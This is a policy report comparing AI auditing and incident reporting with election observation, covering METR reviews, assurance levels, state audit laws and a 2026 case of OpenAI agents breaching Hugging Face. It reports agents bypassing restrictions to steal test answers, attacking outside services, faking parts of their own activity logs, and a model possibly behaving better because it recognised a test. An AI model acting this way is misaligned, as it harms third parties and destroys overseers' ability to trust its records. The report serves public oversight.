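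Saved copies also show when a company changes its rules. According to Gallagher, in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its central commitment to pause development if it couldn't meet its safety thresholds. An auditor who checked Anthropic only against the new version would find no breach. Gallagher criticizes the companies and wants stricter laws, but anyone can check the claim against the old documents.

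Outsiders can do much of this work with little money and without developers' cooperation. Open Terms Archive, a project that invites the public to help, has checked 56 documents from 12 AI services twice a day since November 2025. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that repeatedly asks models about more than 400 social issues and records which requests they refuse. The system has detected policy changes that the companies never announced.

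### Reviewing a judgement

Even when reviewing a developer's overall judgement of risk, a verifier can find specific facts to check. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The main evidence was a survey of 16 of its own staff about whether the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic reported that none of them believed it met the threshold.

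METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* checked this survey result against Anthropic's account of the survey. Five of the 16 respondents had initially given an answer other than "unlikely", and Anthropic had gone back to them. Four then agreed that it was unlikely, but the fifth never directly answered the question. The correct count was therefore 15 out of 16, with one answer missing. Anthropic had counted the missing answer as "unlikely", much as if an election official had counted a blank ballot as a vote against a candidate.

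The recount mattered less than the wording of the survey. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", which covered any chance below 50%. All 15 could have put the chance at 40% and still given the answer that Anthropic took as reassuring. METR judged the evidence inadequate but accepted the conclusion, because of its own tests and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating dangerous research. METR (2026) had used similar reasoning in March, when it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the same model's misaligned actions was very low but said it would have been less confident without several weeks of public use. A developer can't offer evidence from public use before release, or for a model that it keeps in-house.

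METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since METR (2025) examined the first one, using unredacted drafts and follow-up questions. The terms of its work have varied widely. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 without payment and said it was not verifying whether Anthropic had complied with its own policies. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, working from a single internal document.

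| METR's work in 2026 | Access | Developer's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June | Two versions of the model through an API, including its raw reasoning | OpenAI had to approve the text |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September | The model through an API for ten business days | Anthropic could edit the text, and METR signed off on the final version |
| Misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report, October | The internal report only | Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but made no redactions |
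| AI research at Anthropic, November | Extensive internal data | Anthropic could redact, but METR could disclose that it had |

The November work followed Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. With this access, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

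METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR was still free to publish its main conclusions. The public therefore gets a valuable second opinion, but not the figures it would need to check that opinion. In a parallel vote tabulation (PVT), anyone who doubts the observers can compare their figures with the results sheet on the polling station's wall.

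Seeing the same evidence doesn't guarantee agreement either. AISI and Anthropic separately analysed why Claude Mythos 5 attempted a real attack during one of AISI's tests (AISI, 2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested but disagreed about why newer models behaved better. The newer models may have been trained better, or they may have behaved better only because they recognised the test.

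### Four levels of assurance

"Independently audited" could describe an audit done in ten days through an API or over years inside the company. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to distinguish such audits. Their cost estimates are rough.

| Level | Time and access | What an auditor could conclude | What the auditor could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
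| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months, mostly through an API | These tests found no sign of a particular dangerous ability | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months, with internal records and staff interviews | The company's test results are reproducible, and it followed its release rules this time | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years, with full access to all models | The company has no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring equipment, or collusion | Several million dollars a year |
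| AAL-4 | Continuous, with several independent teams and surprise inspections | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even if it is trying to cheat | Completely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, the auditor relies largely on the company's statements for anything outside the tests. METR's ten days with Claude Opus 5.5 were roughly at this level. An AAL-2 auditor gathers evidence directly and can catch a company that reports only its best results. The auditor also checks that the company is serving the model it submitted for testing, which would have cleared up the confusion over o3. METR's November assessment had some of the access that AAL-2 requires, though nobody seems to have assigned it a level.

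Both lower levels are reliable only if the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor. A sample of its records is informative only if the rest are similar, and a company with something to hide would make sure the sample differed from the rest.

Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They judged AAL-3 and AAL-4 infeasible at the time, partly for technical reasons. An AAL-3 auditor needs reliable compute accounting to rule out a secret training run, and at AAL-4 the records must also be secure against forgery by the company. The tools for this were still unfinished.

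The organisational obstacles are just as large. An AAL-3 auditor would have authority to examine any system or decision and would take no payment from the company. An oversight body would read the full reports and could inspect the audit itself. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon, but called both dates uncertain.

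Companies can also refuse access at any level. If they refuse without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do and as the Carter Center did in Venezuela.

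## Can outsiders find the incidents that developers do not report?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. California had required developers to report serious incidents since January, but the state's emergency office said this one did not qualify. Hugging Face found the break-in through its own records and disclosed it publicly before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. Over the next three months, outsiders found more incidents that OpenAI had missed or not fully described.

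### What developers must report

California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). According to a California Assembly analysis of the bill, they have 15 days to do so, or 24 hours to tell law enforcement if the threat is imminent. The 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, so there is no deadline for an incident it never notices. Developers report through a confidential channel, described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The largest developers also use the channel to send periodic summaries of any catastrophic risks they see in their internal models.

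Little of this reaches the public. The law, as published on Counsel Stack, exempts incident reports from California's public records act. The office may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. From 2027 it must also produce a yearly report containing only anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents.

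*Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) describes similar laws passed in New York and Illinois. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that all three states define a critical safety incident identically and require little more in a report than the date and a brief summary. New York has a shorter deadline of 72 hours.

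The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The accompanying code of practice sets deadlines of two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. These reports are confidential too, though Arnold and Llerena note that the act lets the Commission share information with non-EU countries that sign a confidentiality agreement.

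Developers' own promises do little to help outsiders find unreported incidents. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which grades AI companies on safety, asked them how they handle serious incidents. OpenAI described formal response plans, with staff on call. The institute found no information about a reporting framework at Google DeepMind.

### Why California did not require a report

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require actual harm. The harm required ranges from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, so only the fourth kind could apply. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

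Arnold and Llerena assessed the incident against these conditions in July, when few details were public. The agents had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions to steal the answers to a test. This might count as deception, or the agents might have just used every means available. The second condition was arguably met, because the test measured hacking ability and was not designed to provoke an attack on a real company. The third was the hardest to satisfy because the damage fell far short of mass injury.

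The state reached the same conclusion. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold". Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents days after OpenAI did, which did not trigger the law either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

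The definition also depends on whether the model was deceptive or the risk of catastrophe has risen. A developer can't tell either until someone has investigated, yet the report is supposed to give the government the information to start an investigation. Arnold and Llerena would base the duty to report on things that are easier to recognise, such as a security failure or an unexpected ability in a dangerous field. They would also cover unreleased models, like the one in this case.

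A broader reporting duty could lead companies to look less carefully for problems. If a company has to report only what it finds in its risk assessments, it can report less by cutting back on them. Arnold and Llerena therefore want minimum requirements for the assessments, and would let companies submit some reports in anonymous, combined form. They also suggest that companies send a short notice first and a full report once they have dealt with the problem.

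*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) reviewed SB 53 for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research institute, in November 2026, a year after the law passed. SB 53 relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and on public bodies to check it. The review supports this approach as a first step, but concludes that California still has to ensure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. It also describes the sorting of incident reports as an early choice that will shape how the state manages risk for years. One of its authors has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports.

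Eight days later, the Governor of California announced recommendations that include wider incident reporting (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). These are proposals, so the narrow definition still applies.

### Two companies' records of one attack

In its disclosure on 16 July, Hugging Face said that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the whole attack, but that the company did not know whose agent it was. Its evidence came from its own systems, which had recorded more than 17,000 actions by the intruder, according to the newsletter post *Hugging Face & OpenAI Security Incident*, by cobusgreyling.

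OpenAI had the other half of the evidence. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the next few days from a talk OpenAI gave in August. On 19 July OpenAI found that agents had attacked its own internal systems, and it began cancelling the login credentials they had obtained, some of which were for Hugging Face. On 20 July it asked Hugging Face to cancel those credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so, because the intruder had used them. OpenAI realised only then that the two attacks were the same incident. It said so publicly the next day (OpenAI, 2026).

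The credentials showed that Hugging Face's and OpenAI's records described the same incident, just as the name and code on a tally sheet show that two records describe the same polling station. Hugging Face knew what the intruder had done but not who had sent it, while OpenAI knew that its agents had misbehaved but not that they had caused the breach in the news.

This was a favourable case for parallel records. Hugging Face is a technology company with security staff, and it spotted and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI made the connection, as KQED reported. OpenAI also came forward, although the law probably did not require this. If OpenAI had recognised the credentials and kept quiet, Hugging Face would still have had proof of an attack, but perhaps no way to identify the attacker.

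Hugging Face also had no access to OpenAI's traces, the step-by-step records of what each agent did. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to release them, according to *Hugging Face CEO Asks OpenAI for Agent Traces, $100M Compute* (Ticong, 27 July 2026). California's attorney general has opened an investigation, and 15 state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve its evidence, according to *再添新线索* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

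The traces a developer shares may be false. Mission Local reports that METR, which studied the incident with another research group, Redwood Research, found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. A second set of records kept outside the developer's systems can therefore protect an honest developer as well as expose a dishonest one.

### What OpenAI's first accounts left out

OpenAI disclosed the incident in stages. In late July it said that its agents had also got into four other outside services, according to *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (Abdullahi, 2026). On 26 August it published a 37-page technical report, introduced in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*. The report showed that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier warnings, according to *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios,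 2026).

METR and Redwood Research published a separate 91-page analysis on the same day. It gave the public an independent account of how the agents had behaved, but OpenAI had limited its scope. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked the researchers to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July, while Mission Local puts the start of the period at 26 June. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well OpenAI had investigated. OpenAI had noticed irregular activity as early as May, weeks before either start date, so the analysis did not cover it.

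In September, the independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller found some of the missing activity. He told Reuters that OpenAI's agents had taken over two user accounts on Hugging Face and used them to send oddly formatted files to its servers as early as 13 May (Reuters, in Claims Journal, *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses*, 2026). He thought OpenAI could have prevented the July breach if it had caught this activity in May.

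OpenAI replied that its August report had already disclosed the 13 May event, and the report did describe the theft of a Hugging Face user's credential to reach a biology-related file. Researchers who reviewed the new evidence said that the probing of Hugging Face's servers seemed to go beyond that theft. Both sides could be right if OpenAI reported only part of the day's events. The researchers said they had no evidence of an actual breach in May, and neither they nor OpenAI found evidence that the probing was part of the July attack.

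The evidence for OpenAI's involvement in the probing is partly behavioural. Tom Hegel, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne, said the activity matched the agents' known behaviour "to a tee", and Sydney Von Arx of the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, agreed. Similar behaviour is weaker evidence than a shared credential, because other agents might act the same way, but OpenAI did not dispute the attribution.

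By then, outsiders had found two other cases. *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes more than 15,000 edits that agents made to DseWiki, a German programming site, in May and June. Nobody noticed them until late August. *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that agents flooded RubyGems, a library of free software, with 2,000 packages in May and tried to steal access keys. OpenAI said that the agents' tasks had been benign.

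The RubyGems case is the more worrying of the two for anyone who relies on developers' reports. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI's staff learned their AI was responsible only after the Nightingale Collective found the activity. If so, no law could have made OpenAI report it before then.

On 5 October the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that agents had edited its wikis, attacked a shared note-taking tool and burdened its servers with millions of requests. Januschewsky (2026) notes in *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia* that Wikimedia discovered the activity itself and attributed the agents to OpenAI. OpenAI keeps a page, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, with updates for July, August and September. The company calls the Hugging Face breach the most severe activity of this kind that it has identified from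 its models so far.

### Why a count of reports is not a rate

Several public databases collect reports of incidents like these. The AI Incident Database, for example, accepts submissions from anyone and groups news stories that describe the same event. Citizen groups similarly collect reports of election problems by website, phone or text message. Kenyans built an early system of this kind, Ushahidi, to map the violence after their disputed election of December 2007.

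A well-documented entry can prove that something happened. Anyone who doubted the DseWiki story, for example, could look for the edits. But the number of entries depends on how many people are looking and how easy reporting is. In Colombia, Facebook advertisements that asked citizens to report irregularities brought in reports from more municipalities, even as fewer irregularities appeared in the news. Anyone who mapped only the reports would have thought that the advertisements had made cheating worse.

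Reports of AI incidents in 2026 could mislead in the same way. In November the governor's office referred to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models had escaped their test environments. Much of what outsiders reported in September had happened in May and June, before the Hugging Face breach prompted people to look for such incidents. A chart of incidents by report date would show a surge in autumn, though the agents had been active in spring.

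Lists also differ in what they count as an incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) includes events that could have caused harm but did not. The 13 May probing is an incident under that definition, whereas even the July breach is not one under SB 53.

Calculating an incident rate requires the total number of tasks as well as the number of incidents. Twenty incidents is a rate of one in 500 if agents ran 10,000 tasks, but one in 500,000 if they ran 10 million. Only the developer knows how many tasks its agents ran. A verifier with access to the complete logs could estimate the rate by checking a random sample of tasks, much as election observers check a random sample of polling stations. Without that access, outsiders can still roughly estimate the total number of incidents by comparing two lists of incidents.

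### Estimating what neither list contains

Ecologists use this method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark them, release them, and later catch a second batch. If a fifth of the second batch have marks, the first catch was probably about a fifth of all the fish.

Suppose that developers have officially reported 40 incidents, outsiders have independently found 50, and 10 are on both lists. The official list includes 10 of the outsiders' 50 incidents, or 20%. If it includes 20% of all other incidents too, the total is

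40 × 50 / 10 = 200.

The two lists together contain 80 different incidents (40 + 50 − 10), which leaves about 120 of the estimated 200 on neither list. With only 10 matches, the true total could be anywhere from about 135 to 340, even if chance is the only source of error.

The bigger problem is that the calculation assumes an incident's presence on one list is unrelated to its chance of being on the other. In practice, a dramatic incident is likely to be on both, because a developer can hardly leave out something that newspapers have covered, and outsiders investigate what they have read about. In the following example, the lists are the same lengths as before, but the true total is 1,000.

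| | All incidents | On the official list | On the independent list | On both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widely publicised | 20 | 12 | 15 | 9 |
| Hardly noticed | 980 | 28 | 35 | 1 |
| Total | 1,000 | 40 | 50 | 10 |

The official list includes 60% of the publicised incidents but less than 3% of the others. Nine of the ten matches come from the 20 publicised incidents, which makes both lists look far more complete than they are. The estimate is still 200, a fifth of the true number.

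An analyst who suspected this could do the calculation separately for each group. That gives 12 × 15 / 9 = 20 for the publicised incidents and 28 × 35 / 1 = 980 for the rest, and both figures are exactly right. But the second figure depends on a single match. With two matches it would have been 490, and with none there would have been no estimate. The safest conclusion is that 200 is probably too low, by an unknown amount.

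The estimate can also come out too low when a developer acknowledges incidents only after outsiders have made them public, as OpenAI did with some incidents in 2026, according to Reuters. Suppose that 5 of the 10 matches reached the official list this way. These 5 should come off the official list because they are not evidence of how many incidents the developer would have reported by itself. That leaves 35 official reports and 5 matches, and the estimate rises to 35 × 50 / 5 = 350. Anyone who compiles such lists therefore needs to record when each side first learned of each incident.

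Other errors raise the estimate instead. If analysts miss two of the ten matches because the descriptions differ, the estimate becomes 40 × 50 / 8 = 250. The dispute over 13 May shows how easily this could happen, since an analyst might count the stolen credential and the oddly formatted files as one incident or two. Outsiders who search for incidents the developer has not disclosed will also find few matches, so their estimate may be far too high.

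California is in a good position to try the method. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to take reports from the public as well as from developers, according to the text posted by the law firm Sidley. The office could match the two sets of reports itself and publish only how many incidents developers reported, how many the public reported, and how many appeared in both, which would reveal no trade secrets. Outsiders can't do the matching because the developers' reports are confidential and the yearly summary omits names. But if even the Hugging Face breach falls below the threshold, developers may report too few incidents for the office to find any matches.

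### Records that a developer does not control

**Affected companies** have the best evidence, because an agent that breaks into a system usually leaves traces there that the developer can't delete. They also have a reason to investigate, but many have nobody to do it. Reuters described DseWiki as dormant, and 15,000 edits sat there unexamined for months. A victim may also keep quiet out of embarrassment or because it does business with the developer. Hegel wants developers to release more data when their agents affect other companies' systems, which would help smaller victims recognise what had happened to them.

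Cloud providers that rent computing power to developers could detect some incidents, since they may have records of unusual traffic leaving their data centres. The developer does not control those records, but the provider would be reporting one of its largest customers, and their contract probably requires secrecy. A legal duty to report would reduce that conflict of interest. The provider would still have to work out which traffic was an incident and which was ordinary research.

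**Users** can save their conversations and report what a released model did to them. In California, they can report directly to the state. Users are useful for finding common failures because they are numerous and hard to silence. None of them could have reported the July breach from their own use, because a model that OpenAI kept for internal research had mainly caused it.

Employees are the only people outside management who can see internal models at work. SB 53 protects those who report certain risks or breaches of the law, but Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, found that late amendments narrowed this protection to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains the servers and notices strange messages between agents may not be covered.

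California's general labour law protects employees more widely, but mainly when they report a breach of the law. A developer does not breach SB 53 by keeping quiet about an incident below its threshold. Before SB 53 passed, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which supports people who report problems at AI companies, welcomed a proposal by state advisers to protect good-faith reports about risks as well as violations. But it said the proposals as a whole fell short of international standards. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

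The state keeps employees' reports out of public records too. This protects the people who file them, but the public may hear nothing unless the state acts. Some insiders talk to journalists instead, as Reuters' two sources on RubyGems apparently did. But those sources could describe the incident only after outsiders had found it, because until then nobody at OpenAI had known there was anything to report.

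## What makes an observer credible, and do AI auditors meet that standard?

Victims, users and employees can supply evidence about an AI developer, but the public needs a reason to trust whoever weighs it. Election observers can't order a recount or fine anybody, so they have influence only if people believe them. Two declarations launched at the United Nations, one for international organisations in 2005 and one for citizen groups in 2012, set out how observers should earn that trust.

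### What observers promise

Both declarations require neutrality. Observers may want a fair election, but they must not favour any candidate or party, and they sign a pledge to that effect.

Under the 2005 declaration, a mission should take no money or logistical support from the government whose election it is observing, and should disclose its funding sources on reasonable request. Under the 2012 declaration, citizen groups should also disclose who funds them.

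The host government may not interfere in a mission's choice of observers. Observers also publish their methods with their findings, as CCMG did in Zambia, so readers can judge how reliable an estimate is.

Under the 2005 declaration, organisations should not send a mission if its presence would probably lend legitimacy to a clearly undemocratic election. A mission that is already in the country can leave, as the Carter Center left Venezuela in 2024. Citizen groups can't leave, but they can refuse to endorse a bad process, as the Zimbabwe Electoral Support Network did in 2013. However, a mission's departure may suit an authority that wants no witnesses.

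### Why observers don't certify results

Observers describe what they saw and compare it with national law and the country's international commitments. They let the election authority and the courts decide who won, since those bodies have the legal power to decide and are accountable for the decision. The UN has certified a few elections, including Côte d'Ivoire's in 2010, but only with a special mandate.

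The evidence also rarely supports a simple yes or no. Suppose the voting was orderly but officials shut observers out of a fifth of the counts. Observers can report both facts, but to certify the election or refuse to, they have to reduce them to a single verdict. If they certify it, the winner will quote the certificate and ignore the other findings.

A clean certificate is more valuable to a candidate than a long report with reservations, so the candidate has more reason to look for a lenient certifier. AI auditors may face the same pressure to be lenient, because some US states have begun to give an auditor's approval weight in court.

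### Missions that praise bad elections

Once refusing observers began to look suspicious, some governments started inviting friendlier ones. Debre and Morgenbesser (2017), in *Out of the Shadows*, call these shadow observation groups and argue that authoritarian governments use them to gain legitimacy.

In *Zombies Ahead*, Bush, Cottiero and Prather (2024) collected data on the organisations that observed elections between 2000 and 2020. The number of high-quality monitors levelled off, while the number of low-quality ones kept growing. Countries were more likely to host low-quality monitors if they had ties to authoritarian powers that promote such monitors, or belonged to regional organisations run by authoritarian governments. Those countries might have looked for friendly observers anyway, so the correlation doesn't prove that their allies were responsible.

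An observer's good reputation doesn't guarantee a credible assessment either. At Azerbaijan's 2013 presidential election, OSCE observers rated the count bad or very bad at 58% of the polling stations where they watched it. But a joint delegation from the European Parliament and the Council of Europe's assembly said that the process it had observed around election day was free, fair and transparent.

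Good and bad election observation missions look much the same to a voter watching the news, because both have badges and hold press conferences. Nobody licenses international observers, so a bad mission can't be punished by revoking its licence. The public has to judge a mission by how long it stayed, what it measured and who paid for it.

### Observers need money too

Observers who refuse the authority's money have to find funding elsewhere. Many citizen groups in poorer countries have relied on money from foreign governments, especially the United States, often through organisations such as NDI. In March 2025 the US government said it was cancelling 83% of USAID's programmes, and it closed the aid agency that July. NDI and many of the groups it supported lost much of their funding.

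A parallel vote tabulation (PVT) takes so much preparation that it is particularly hard to save with late donations. Some groups, including CCMG in Zambia, have carried on.

Foreign funding also gives hostile governments an argument against observers. Russia, for example, labelled the monitoring group Golos a foreign agent. Observers can be independent of the authority they watch and still depend on a donor, so they disclose their funding to let others judge whether that dependence matters.

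### Illinois: a yearly audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of large AI developers. California and New York require safety frameworks and incident reports, but not audits.

The audits start on 1 January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). They apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A first violation of the law can cost up to $1 million, which is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered. Later violations can cost up to $3 million.

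The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) bars either side from having a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The amendment is a version from May whose audit rules match the law firm's summary of the signed act. The state doesn't license auditors, but they must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting experts in frontier AI safety. The audit rules don't limit how many years a firm can audit the same developer, or stop its staff from taking a job with that developer afterwards.

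Auditors must get access to all the materials they reasonably need, but the developer may make them read the documents on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. These limits protect secrets but leave the evidence with the developer. A Venezuelan party agent who could read the tally sheet but not take a copy would have had no evidence to show the next morning.

The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, which includes following its own safety framework. The auditor doesn't have to say whether that framework is any good, so a developer that promises little can pass easily.

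Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows. Under the May text, the state receives only the redacted copy, even if it asks for more. Officials would therefore struggle to tell whether a redaction protects a trade secret or hides an embarrassing failure.

### The FRONTIER Act: licensed auditors

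The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July, would give the government more control over auditors. It proposes two kinds of audit, required according to a developer's revenue and AI spending for the previous three years. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending would need a yearly compliance audit, under rules close to those in Illinois. One with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private auditor licensed by the government.

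A new official in the Department of Commerce would license the IVOs, write the rules on conflicts of interest and require IVOs to report their funding sources. The developer would still choose which IVO to hire. The IVO could demand unredacted records and access to staff and systems, and would examine both internal and released models. A developer that refused access could face fines of up to $1 million a day. The IVO would have to describe any material limit on its work in its report.

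The IVO would report at least every six months, to the department and the developer at the same time, which would make it harder for the developer to get an unwelcome finding softened before the government saw it. The developer would then have 14 days to say in writing what it was doing about each recommended correction, and the IVO would have another seven to say whether that was enough. The Belfer Center researchers had found few public responses to serious findings. Under the bill, ignoring an IVO's recommendations would be illegal, but developers' replies would go to the IVO and the government, not the public.

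The public would get a summary and a redacted report, as in Illinois. But if federal officials or participating state attorneys general thought a redaction was too broad, they could have the department check it against the full text.

Under the bill, IVOs would also have to make the kind of overall judgement that election observers avoid, by deciding whether a developer's precautions were adequate. The bill defines adequate precautions as those that ensure a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two honest IVOs could easily disagree about whether a developer had met that standard.

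An IVO would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. But victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed IVO only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, not carelessness, and they would have to prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence.

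The FRONTIER Act is not law. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### California and Virginia: auditors first, audits later

California has made rules for AI auditors without requiring any developer to hire one. One of two bills that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to decide by 1 January 2028 how auditors can qualify as independent verification organizations, or IVOs (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). An IVO may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. It must report yearly to the agency and the legislature on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding. The law doesn't require it to publish its findings about a particular developer.

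The bill's sponsors had wanted it to do more. According to the California Assembly analysis, an earlier version would have created a state commission to oversee auditors, and several tech trade associations opposed the bill. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes another version that would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met an accredited private body's standards. Under the final law, an audit counts as relevant evidence in court but doesn't settle the case. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls the result a voluntary framework.

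The second law sets up a public register of auditors by 1 January 2029. After that date, only registered auditors may sell or carry out the audits the law covers. Anyone can report a registered auditor for misconduct. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) forbids auditors to assess systems they helped design or run. It also bars people from the audit team if they worked on the subject of the audit at the company in the previous 12 months. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's rules instead.

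The legislature weakened one of the safeguards. An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final version bars them only during the audit, so an auditor could finish a favourable report and apply for a job there days later. The report goes to the audited company.

Virginia's HB 797 tells a state commission to study how to license IVOs and recommend legislation, which lawmakers could consider in early 2027, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition campaigns for such laws and advised legislators in Illinois and California. Connecticut has already authorised a pilot with up to five IVOs. Their approval would help a company in court but not fully protect it, as the Institute for Law & AI notes.

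### The White House accord: hired by New Year's Eve

The arrangement with the nearest deadline is voluntary. In September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord gave no dates. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

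Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. None of the announced deadlines covers publishing their findings, either. The companies have until 31 January to put minimum standards for their technical safety controls in place, so they may hire auditors a month before there are any standards to audit against.

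Desai (2026) writes in *Schellman CEO* that the accord doesn't say who is qualified to do the audits, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that designed its safety controls, agree on a narrow scope and receive a favourable report. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would probably gain from stricter accreditation, but her example shows how two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality.

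### How the rules compare

| | Who selects the observer or auditor? | Who pays? | Who gives permission? | Access | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International observers | The mission, once invited | Anyone except the host government | The host government accredits them | All stages of the election | Findings and methods; funding on request |
| Citizen observers | The group itself | Donors who create no conflict of interest | Usually the election authority accredits them | Voting and counting, where the law allows | Findings, methods and sources of funding |
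| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Developer | No licence needed | What the audit reasonably needs, under the developer's security rules | Summary and redacted report |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Developer, if it wants an audit | Developer | The state designates IVOs and registers auditors | Not set by SB 813 | Register of auditors, but no report on the developer |
| Virginia HB 797 | Under study | Under study | Under study | Under study | Under study |
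| FRONTIER Act (IVOs) | Developer | Developer | Commerce Department | Unredacted records, staff and systems | Summary and redacted report, with official review of redactions |
| White House accord | Developer | Developer | No licence needed | Not covered by the December deadlines | Not covered by the December deadlines |

Every AI auditing arrangement that has moved beyond the study stage lets the developer choose and pay its auditor. International election observers would violate their own declaration if they accepted either condition.

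The rules for AI auditors can be better than those for election observers on permission and access. An election authority usually accredits the people who will observe it, and can turn them away. An AI developer wouldn't control an IVO's licence, and under the FRONTIER Act a court could fine the developer for withholding records, which is legal backing that many observer groups would welcome.

### The case for private auditors

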